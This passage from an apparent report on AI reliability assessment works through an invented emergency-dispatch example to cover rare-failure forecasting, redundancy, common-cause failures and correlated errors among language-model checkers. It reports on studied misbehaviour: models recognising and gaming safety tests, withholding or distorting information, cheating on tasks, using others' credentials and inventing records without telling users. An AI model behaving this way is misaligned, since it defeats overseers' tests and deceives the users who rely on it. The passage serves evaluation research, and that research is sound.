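Strong evidence from elsewhere can therefore save more than a decade, but only if it supports a claim stricter than the target. If the assessor is 90% confident only that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, then ε equals p₀, the exponentials cancel, and her guaranteed confidence stays at 90% after any number of clean calls. This is because her remaining 10% of doubt might all concern failure rates just above the target, which a test can hardly distinguish from rates that just meet it.

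For a short program in a nuclear plant, the initial 90% confidence could come from inspecting the code and proving parts of it correct. A trained ranking model allows little inspection or proof of this kind, so its supplier would need to give people another reason to start with so much confidence.

### Forecasting from a smaller sample

An ordinary test records only whether the model failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) shows how to use near misses too. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same query safely 999 times and harmfully once. The paper calls the chance of a harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability*. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

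Much of the risk comes from the few worst queries. Let Q(*n*) be the elicitation probability reached or exceeded by only one query in *n*. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(*n*) tends to fall as a power of *n*, so it shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 0.01. The second probability is the square root of the first, so the logarithm has halved. If the pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of 0.1 and the worst in 100,000 about 0.32. A test of 1,000 queries might well show no failure, although one is quite likely once the model is in wide use. To make a real forecast, the researchers fit a line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

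The researchers tried this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each, using requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

Of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical method. The paper also reports that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for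 the simpler method, which is encouraging because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt when the model refused. The method also needs a specified behaviour to look for, so it doesn't help with hazards nobody has listed. The emergency service could still borrow the basic idea by running each old call through the ranking model a thousand times, with small random changes if the model always gives the same answer, and looking closely at calls that sometimes get too low a rank.

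Researchers at OpenAI have since developed *Deployment Simulation*, which uses real conversations instead of invented queries. They take users' conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a trial that used about 1.3 million conversations to test four models from the GPT-5 series for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed significantly between versions, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests.

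The researchers fixed their predictions for one model, GPT-5.4, before they looked at any data from real use. This guards well against hindsight, but they analysed the other three models afterwards. The 92% also concerns only the direction of a change, while a risk assessment needs its size. And 1.3 million conversations isn't many for this purpose. Even if one model had taken part in all of them without a failure, the rule of three would allow a failure rate of up to about 1 in 430,000. Jones and colleagues note that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, and that rate would mean about 2,300 failures in every billion.

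### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a pump, a language model can often detect that it is being tested. The Decoder reports that when researchers asked a model whether it was in a test, it correctly identified standard safety tests at least 98.9% of the time. If models behave differently in tests, the results may be a poor guide to real use, however many trials are run.

*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reports that special training reduced the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 model withheld or distorted relevant information from 13% to 0.4%. Rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI warned that a growing ability to recognise tests might have affected the results. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese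 models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how often six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six respected them less often in the test, although one would expect a model to behave better when it knows that someone is checking.

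Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because it took the warning for a trick.

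Hsu and Arnesen then checked this with an experiment. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose substantially improved their results, and telling them a wrong one made them substantially worse. This is better evidence than the comparison with real use, because the researchers could match the cases in that comparison only approximately.

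A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) points the other way. It put Anthropic models in a situation that tempted them to cheat, with or without a sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark. The sentence reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it compares the two versions on a single situation. But if the result is right, an assessor can't correct for test recognition by adding a fixed margin, because the effect can change in size or even direction from one model to the next.

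In the study by Hsu and Arnesen, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, which OpenAI saw as a reason for optimism. The test may therefore still help to choose between models even if its failure rates are wrong, but the evidence for this is weak because it comes from only six models.

Measurements of how often models recognise tests may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic has tried to make its tests more realistic by building them from records of real work inside the company. OpenAI does something similar with agents, using a second model to imitate the responses of the agents' software tools, but it admits that inconsistencies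 in those responses can reveal that the task isn't real.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, has explained how a model's ability to recognise tests affects the argument that it is safe. People's initial confidence that a model has no harmful tendencies comes from what they know about its training. Passing tests raises that confidence only if the tests would reliably have revealed such tendencies. For illustration, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. If the tests would reveal it nine times in ten, a clean result reduces the chance to about 1%. If the model recognises most of the tests, so that they would reveal the tendency only two times in ten, a clean result reduces the chance only to about 8%.

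Watching the model in real use avoids some of these problems, but OpenAI notes that rare failures may take a long time to appear and that monitors may miss them. Safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next. OpenAI therefore uses AI agents as auditors, which keep changing a task until the audited model misbehaves. These auditors have found models that used other people's credentials and models that invented records to replace lost ones without telling the user. One such case in a million attempts shows that the failure exists, but not how often it happens in ordinary work, because the auditor was deliberately searching for it.

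## When redundancy reduces risk

The emergency service would need 15 years of calls to show that a single model ranks fewer than 1 in 10,000 life-threatening calls too low. Redundancy seems to reduce the testing time. If two checks each fail once in 100 calls, and they fail independently, both fail on the same call only once in 10,000. By the rule of three, 300 calls without a failure would support a rate of 1 in 100, so the service could test each check in about two months.

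The shortcut depends on the word "independently".

### Forms of redundancy

An organisation can back up an AI system in several ways, which cover different failures. The examples in the table are invented.

| Form | In the emergency service | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | A spare server runs the same model | Broken hardware, or a power cut in one building | Faults in the model, which both copies share |
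| Diverse designs | A second supplier's model also ranks each call | Faults that only one supplier's model has | Calls that are hard for both models |
| Successive safeguards | Old calls replayed before an update, then the second check, then the dispatcher | Errors that get past one stage but are visible at a later one | Causes that defeat several stages |
| A simple checker | A fixed rule gives the top rank to any call with the words "not breathing" | Gross errors by the complex model | Anything the rule doesn't mention |
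| A safe state | None for a patient who is waiting | Any failure that someone or something detects in time | Failures that go unnoticed |

Engineers call the use of different designs *diversity*, and successive safeguards of different kinds *defence in depth*.

Identical copies are the cheapest form of redundancy, but they give no guarantee against design faults. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explain in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that an input that triggers a fault in one copy triggers the same fault in all the others. They mention a partial exception at Tandem, a computer maker, which ran two copies of its software slightly out of step. The system survived 82% of the failures that software caused, because many of them depended on the exact state of the machine.

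A system can also try again with a slightly different input. In one experiment that Littlewood and colleagues describe, the chance that a program would fail again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. The emergency service could reword each call slightly and rank it again, which would cost very little. But rewording can't restore words that the speech-to-text software has lost.

People can read a simple checker and test it thoroughly. In other industries, such a program might keep the commands to a machine within fixed safe limits, whatever the main software does. Littlewood and colleagues ask how likely this kind of check is to fail at the same time as the software it guards. The fault tree suggests an answer for the rule about "not breathing". Of the model's 40 errors a year, about 24 happen because it gives too little weight to the symptoms and 16 because the text has lost the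 key words. The rule might catch some of the 24, but it would miss nearly all of the 16 because it reads the same text as the model.

### Systems without a safe state

Redundancy is much easier when the system can safely stop. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe two cases. Swedish State Railways used a pair of programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a pair of programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If the disagreement lasted, the system disconnected, which was acceptable because the crew had backup procedures for flying and landing without it. Two programs are enough in such cases because nobody needs to know right away which one is wrong.

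Emergency dispatch has no safe state equivalent to a red signal. If the model ranks a call low and the second check ranks it high, someone has to decide between them. Leaving the call unanswered may kill the patient, while moving every disputed call to the top delays other patients. The service can prepare a fallback, such as having dispatchers take calls in order and read questions from a card. This provides a reduced service, not a safe state, and works only if enough dispatchers are on duty and have practised it.

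Some AI systems can stop safely at some stages of their work but not at others. An agent that is about to delete files can usually wait for a person to approve, though this causes some delay. But if an operator stops an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database, both databases may be unusable. Assessors should therefore ask what happens if the system stops at each stage of its work.

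Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, cautiously assume that there is no safe state and that nobody else can take over, so a failure counts even if the system detects it. This assumption seems to fit the emergency service better than the railway example does.

### One cause, many failures

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the power grid. Its emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site and left only one of the plant's 13 generators working. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down.

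Most of the generators needed seawater for cooling, but three used air. The flood disabled two of these three by reaching their electrical panels. The differences in cooling didn't help, because the flood could disable any generator through some other part. The third, at reactor 6, survived and supplied reactor 5 as well, and neither reactor melted down.

If each of 12 generators had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, all 12 would fail together once in 10²⁴ attempts. This calculation leaves out any single event, such as a flood, that could disable all of them at once.

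The *beta-factor model* is a simple way to include shared causes. Let *p* be the probability that a check fails and β the share of its failures that come from a cause that disables both checks. The probability that both fail is then about

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

For p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this gives a joint failure probability of 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108. Independent checks would give p² = 0.0001, so a shared cause behind a tenth of the failures makes joint failure about 11 times as likely.

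Adding a third check of the same kind would reduce the result only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, whereas keeping two checks and halving β would reduce it to 0.00059. Spending money on separating the two checks may therefore reduce risk more than spending it on a third.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extremes for AI safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail with probability 0.1 and are independent, the chance that all of them fail together is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail under the same conditions, the chance is 1 in 10, the same as with a single safeguard. With a β of 0.1, it would be about 1 in 100.

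The beta-factor model is crude, since it assumes that a shared cause always disables every check. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Handbook Vol. 1* lists two alternatives, the alpha-factor and multiple-Greek-letter models, which can also represent causes that disable only part of a group. Nuclear engineers have worked on common-cause failures for decades, and Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* dates the first guidance on modelling them to 1975. In the NRC's experience assessing deficiencies at plants, a raised chance of common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the risk. Nuclear engineers can estimate β from long records of pumps and valves. Developers of AI checks have few comparable records, so a β of 0.1 for two AI models would be mostly a guess.

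### From 0.4 delayed responses to 3.2

The estimate of 0.4 delayed responses a year assumed that the second check misses 5% of the model's errors. But the second check reads the same text as the model. If it catches all 24 errors in which the model misjudged the symptoms and misses all 16 in which the text lost the key words, it misses 40% of the errors. The calculation becomes

2,000 × 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 3.2 delayed responses a year,

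eight times the earlier figure. If one in ten of these delays leads to a death, as in the earlier example, the service should expect a death about every three years instead of every 25. The second check is still useful, because without it there would be 8 delayed responses a year.

The test described earlier, in which staff deliberately rank old calls too low, wouldn't reveal this problem. Most of those calls have clear text, so a check that finds "crushing chest pain" next to a low rank will easily spot the mistake. The check could catch 95% of planted errors but only 60% of real ones. A better test uses calls that the model itself ranked too low.

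Forty real errors a year are enough for a rough estimate of the check's miss rate. If the check misses 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 55%, well above 5%. But the service has to know about all 40, including those nobody caught at the time, so it needs the reports from ambulance crews that its control structure left out.

### Why separate programs fail together

Even two models with separate text, suppliers and power could fail on the same calls. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in their analysis of *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote.

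They imagined choosing a program at random from all those that programmers might write to a given specification. For each input *x*, let θ(x) be the probability that such a program fails. Littlewood and colleagues call this the difficulty of the input. Two programs chosen separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that the system meets in use, the probability that both fail is

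E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much the difficulty varies. The first term on the right is the answer for independent failures. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Programs whose authors never met will therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, unless no input is harder than any other.

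For example, suppose that 95% of life-threatening calls are easy and no model gets them wrong. The other 5% are hard, and each model ranks 40% of them too low. Each model then fails on 2% of all life-threatening calls. Two models both fail on 5% × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.8%, or 16 calls a year, because once one model has failed, the call must be a hard one, and the other has a 40% chance of failing too. If their failures were independent across all life-threatening calls, both would fail on only 0.04%, or less than one call a year.

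Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method, A and B, has its own difficulty function, and the probability that both programs fail becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, two programs can, in theory, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

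Suppose one model reads the transcript of a call and another checks the caller's voice for signs of distress. The text model has trouble with people who sob or whisper, and the audio model with people who calmly describe a heart attack. Calm callers usually speak clearly, so the text model tends to handle them well. If the two groups never overlapped, each model could fail on 2% of calls without both ever failing on the same call.

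Real calls won't divide so neatly, and Littlewood and colleagues say that nobody could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They also warn that using different methods doesn't always help. If the audio model were much worse than the text model overall, two text models might be better. In systems where two out of three programs must agree, different methods can sometimes make the result worse. They still generally advise forcing differences between methods when the methods are about equally good.

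### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in the 1980s, before Leveson developed STPA. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

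The experiment produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. Each had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran each one on a million more and compared its answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, while independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

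The results for some pairs were even worse. One of the Virginia programs failed in 323 cases, and one of the Irvine programs failed in all of them. The Irvine program was right in 99.9% of all cases, so it would have looked like an excellent backup, but it would have caught none of the Virginia program's errors.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

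Redundancy still helped. On average, one program failed in 0.07% of cases, while a group of three, deciding by majority, failed in 0.004%. That is about 17 times better, although independent failures would have made it over 600 times better. Reliability also varied widely, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

### The dispute over the experiment

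The experiment annoyed supporters of N-version programming, particularly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students. They argued that it was a small classroom exercise with casual methods and too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered nearly five years later in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the critics at length but is still one side's account.

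Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had much lower failure rates than those in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates had been published. They also found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. The group had counted identical faults, but different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Its later specification was 64 pages long and included design details, which left less room for programs to differ.

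The best evidence for Knight and Leveson is a NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities. One of their critics, John Kelly, took part in it. According to Knight and Leveson, it used methods close to those of the later UCLA study and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. This makes it hard to blame the result on careless students in one experiment, though all these programs were small and written by students.

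Part of the dispute was about what counts as a failure. One critic argued that a group of programs produces a wrong result only if a majority make similar errors. If their errors differ, the vote produces no answer. Knight and Leveson objected that by this standard, a program that stopped every time it ran would be perfectly reliable. The critic has a point about the railway, where no answer means a red signal, but Knight and Leveson are right about an emergency call, where giving no answer is itself a failure.

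They had concluded only that independence did not hold for the problem they studied, and that users of N-version programming should not rely on it for extremely high reliability. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, added that experiments can't establish independence at very low failure rates. The emergency service has the same problem on a smaller scale. Testing the two checks together would again take 15 years, so the shortcut saves time only if the service already knows that the checks are independent.

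Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with them again. Versions written by the same language model may well share more faults than programs written by students 3,000 miles apart.

### More checks, more alarms

A second check also adds false alarms. Suppose that two checks each miss 5% of the ranking model's errors and each raise a false alarm on 3% of ordinary calls. The service has to decide how many checks must agree before it moves a call up the queue. If the checks are independent, the results are:

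| Rule | Errors missed | False alarms on ordinary calls |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 5% | 3% |
| Two checks, either can raise the alarm | 0.25% | 5.9% |
| Two checks, both must agree | 9.75% | 0.09% |
| Three checks, two must agree | 0.7% | 0.26% |

The 5.9% comes from 1 − 0.97². Of the 100,000 calls a year, 98,000 are not life-threatening, so this rule produces nearly 5,800 false alarms to catch at most 40 errors. At least 99 in 100 alarms would be false, and a dispatcher might reasonably stop taking them seriously. Requiring both checks to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more errors than one check alone. Adding a third check makes it possible to have fewer false alarms than the first rule and fewer missed errors than the second.

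Interactions between safeguards can make their combined error rate higher than the rate calculated from testing each one separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that a stack of seven safeguards around a language model wrongly refused 83% of harmless test requests, although the separate tests had predicted 60%.

Redundancy can also have less obvious drawbacks. In a 2004 paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards could make nuclear sites less safe. One reason is that extra safeguards make a system more complex and create new ways for it to fail. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, engineers had added metal plates as a safety measure. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. In the emergency service, a second check that can change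 ranks could itself put calls in the wrong order, and using another supplier would give an attacker more people to try to bribe.

Another problem is shirking, since people may do less when they think someone else is checking. The supplier may take less care over the ranking model because the service has a second check, while the dispatcher assumes that two programs have already looked at the call.

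Sagan's remaining concern was that people operate a system more boldly when they believe it is safer. Suppose the managers respond to the second check by having fewer dispatchers on duty, and the dispatchers now fail to correct 50% of the errors that reach them instead of 20%. There would then be 2,000 × 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 8 delayed responses a year. This is the same number as with the original staff and no second check, so the managers would have reduced the wage bill but not the delays.

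Redundancy can still be a good idea. Sagan's mechanisms are possibilities, and their strength depends on the organisation. But they give the service a reason to measure how dispatchers behave before and after it installs a new check.

### Choosing a design

A sensible first step is to list which safeguards each cause in the fault tree would defeat. The most worrying cause is the one that would defeat the most safeguards. In the emergency service, this is the loss of key words from the text, which affects the model, the second check and any dispatcher who reads the text instead of playing the recording.

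The service can then compare several remedies. Suppose better speech-to-text software would halve the number of calls that lose their key words. Suppose also an audio check would miss 15% of the model's errors, whatever their cause, and would raise false alarms on 3% of ordinary calls, as the text check does. All these figures are invented.

| Design | Delayed responses a year | False alarms a year |
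|---|---|---|
| The present text check | 3.2 | 2,940 |
| The text check with better speech-to-text software | 1.6 | 2,940 |
| An audio check instead of the text check | 1.2 | 2,940 |
| Both checks, either can raise the alarm | 0.48 | about 5,790 |

The audio check misses 15% of planted errors and the text check only 5%, but the audio check would be the better of the two in use because it doesn't depend on the text. Dung and Mai similarly think AI safety research should often favour techniques that fail under different conditions over more reliable ones that fail together.

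Using both checks gives the fewest delayed responses. Compared with the audio check alone, it prevents about 0.7 delays a year but adds about 2,850 false alarms, or roughly 4,000 for each delay prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long false alarms take to clear and whether dispatchers keep responding to them.

Better speech-to-text software is less effective here than the audio check, but it removes a cause of errors, which ISO/IEC ranks above catching errors afterwards. It also adds no alarms and helps the dispatchers who read the text. The service might start with it and add the audio check if the results are still not good enough.

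Aircraft makers have faced the same choice between building diverse versions and making one version well. Airbus used different versions of its flight control software on the A320. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because separate teams would have had to limit their communication with the systems engineers. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing considered this communication an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor, which protects against faults in the chips without keeping the engineers apart.

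## Whether AI checkers and human reviewers fail independently

An emergency service that buys a second AI model from another supplier can't keep the two models' development separate, as an aircraft maker can with two teams of engineers. Both suppliers may have trained their models on much of the same public text, so the service has to compare the models' mistakes to find out whether they fail together.

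### Measuring shared errors

Suppose the service tests its ranking model and another supplier's checker on 100 old life-threatening calls, picked because they are difficult. Both models read the same text and give a rank from 1 to 5, and the right rank is always 1. The counts are invented.

| | Checker right | Checker wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking model right | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| Ranking model wrong | 4 | 6 | 10 |
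| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The checker is wrong on 10% of all calls, but on 60% of the calls that the ranking model gets wrong. The event tree should use the 60% rate. If the two models failed independently, both would be wrong on about one call in 100 instead of six. The 60% rate is imprecise because it is based on only ten misses by the ranking model, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

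It also matters whether the two models make the same mistake. Suppose they give the same wrong rank on five of the six calls that both get wrong, or 83%. If they picked among the four wrong ranks at random, they would match only a quarter of the time. Different wrong ranks are less dangerous, because software can alert the dispatcher whenever the ranks differ. Here it would flag five of the ranking model's ten errors: the four calls that the checker gets right and the one where it gives a different wrong rank. But this percentage doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, so two models that shared a single error in a million calls could still score 100%.

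Simple agreement is a poor guide to shared errors, because accurate models agree most of the time anyway. In the table, both models are right or both are wrong on 92% of the calls. Independent models with 90% accuracy would manage 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A measure called *error consistency* divides the excess agreement by the largest excess possible:

(0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56.

A value of 0 means that the errors are independent, and 1 means that the models err on exactly the same calls.

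When two checks have the same error rate, as here, error consistency equals the ordinary correlation ρ between their errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed use this correlation in an exact formula for the chance that both checks fail on the same input:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

For the table, this gives 0.01 + 0.556 × 0.09 = 0.06, which matches the six calls. As with the beta factor, a little dependence makes joint failure much more likely when failures are rare. If two checks each fail once in 100 calls, a correlation of only 0.2 makes joint failure about 21 times as likely as it would be if they were independent.

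### Better models, more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 language models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, Stanford's leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, compared with about 13% for random choice. On HELM they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

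Choosing models from different companies did less to prevent shared errors than a buyer might hope. On HELM, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs did. Pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average did so nearly 14 points more often. On the Hugging Face questions, the effects were closer, at about 7 points for sharing a company and 5 for higher accuracy. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

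Random choice is a weak baseline, however. Exam writers try to make the wrong answers tempting, and a good model will rule out the silly ones, so its remaining mistakes should cluster on the tempting ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A faulty answer key can also make models agree on "wrong" answers. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. For six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one answer was right. The test had over 12,000 questions, so these few can't explain the general pattern. Still, an assessor who finds near-perfect agreement on an error should check the answer key first.

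In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended error consistency to treat different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to each option. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

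They also found that models give higher marks to models similar to themselves. Nine models, working without an answer key, marked free-text answers from 39 models. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). After the researchers controlled for accuracy, every judge's marks still rose with similarity, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

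A likely reason is that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer themselves. Kim and colleagues saw the same inflation in their data. In the emergency service, a checker that works out its own rank and compares it with the ranking model's would pass every wrong rank that it had also reached.

### Predicting which models fail together

It would help to know, before running a long test, which pairs of models fail separately. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from how models write. They collected about 190,000 replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file-compression program. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than two that don't. The researchers shuffled each text to estimate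 how much of this saving came merely from using the same characters, then removed that part.

They then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. To account for tempting wrong answers, they compared each pair's shared failures with those of the other 36 models on the same questions. After they adjusted for accuracy and similarity of meaning, pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer failures on all ten benchmarks. The average correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). Shared failure was about half as strong among the least similar fifth of pairs as among the most similar fifth, but still above chance.

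A correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation, and the result was unclear on six of the ten benchmarks individually. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a combined system more reliable. The method could help a buyer narrow ten possible checkers to three, but the buyer would still have to test those three on real errors.

### From exam questions to working checks

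In practice, a checker usually accepts or rejects another model's output. That may be easier than answering a question from scratch, so the exam results could exaggerate the problem. Two studies from 2026 used tasks closer to real checking.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one statement followed from another. On the main set of 1,000 items, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. A majority vote of nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Their average correlation (ρ) was 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges under the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of judges.

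Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. But when the nine models judged which of two responses was better, they were still equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also had models choose between two responses, and their panel included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On 400 pairs of responses, these three were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, the same as in the invented table. At an error rate of 8%, when one of them is wrong, a given one of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time. The errors of these leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models from Google.

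Smaller open models made very different mistakes from the leading ones, with an average correlation of only 0.07, but they were wrong about a third of the time. The joint-failure formula shows what this would mean for a second check on a leading model that errs 8% of the time:

| Second check | Errors missed | Correct answers wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | about 60% | about 3.5% |
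| A smaller open model | about 45% | about 33% |

The smaller model would catch more errors, but it would also object to a third of the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when models voted. A mixed panel of 11 models provided more independent information than the three leading models, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate on the same 400 pairs (91.5% against 93.3%). The mixed panel did better on a set of safety questions.

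The general finding seems to carry over from exams to checking, but the size of the correlation varies with the task and the models. Each judge in these studies also worked alone, whereas the emergency service's second check can see the priority it is reviewing and might defer to it. The service therefore can't use 0.56 in its own calculation, and it still needs the test on its ranking model's real errors.

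### Difficult cases or shared weaknesses

Two checks may fail together because they have the same weakness or, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, because some inputs are harder than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to separate these explanations for their seven safeguards. They tested 100 harmful requests with each safeguard and with none, three times each, and recorded which requests succeeded.

Even without a safeguard, repeated runs tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. A correlation between two safeguards therefore suggests a problem with the pairing only if it exceeds that level. When one safeguard that blocked nearly everything was excluded, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, so no pair was clearly above it. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded without safeguards reduced the average correlation by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171.

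This doesn't mean that the safeguards are independent. The estimates are also imprecise, with a typical interval about 0.34 wide, and on a second, better-protected model, difficulty explained only about half as much. But the result suggests that choosing safeguards that seem different may help little if the same requests are hard for all of them.

Kohli reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among people, while Alotaibi and Ahmed measured it by the behaviour of the unprotected model. If a sentence is easy for people but hard for every language model, Kohli's method counts the shared errors as a weakness of the models, and the other method counts them as difficulty. For the emergency service, the remedy is probably the same either way, because adding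 another model that reads the text won't help much with a call that is hard for all such models.

### Seven alignment techniques

Nobody can yet measure how often safeguards against a very advanced AI system would fail together, because those failures haven't happened. Dung and Mai instead reasoned about which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended.

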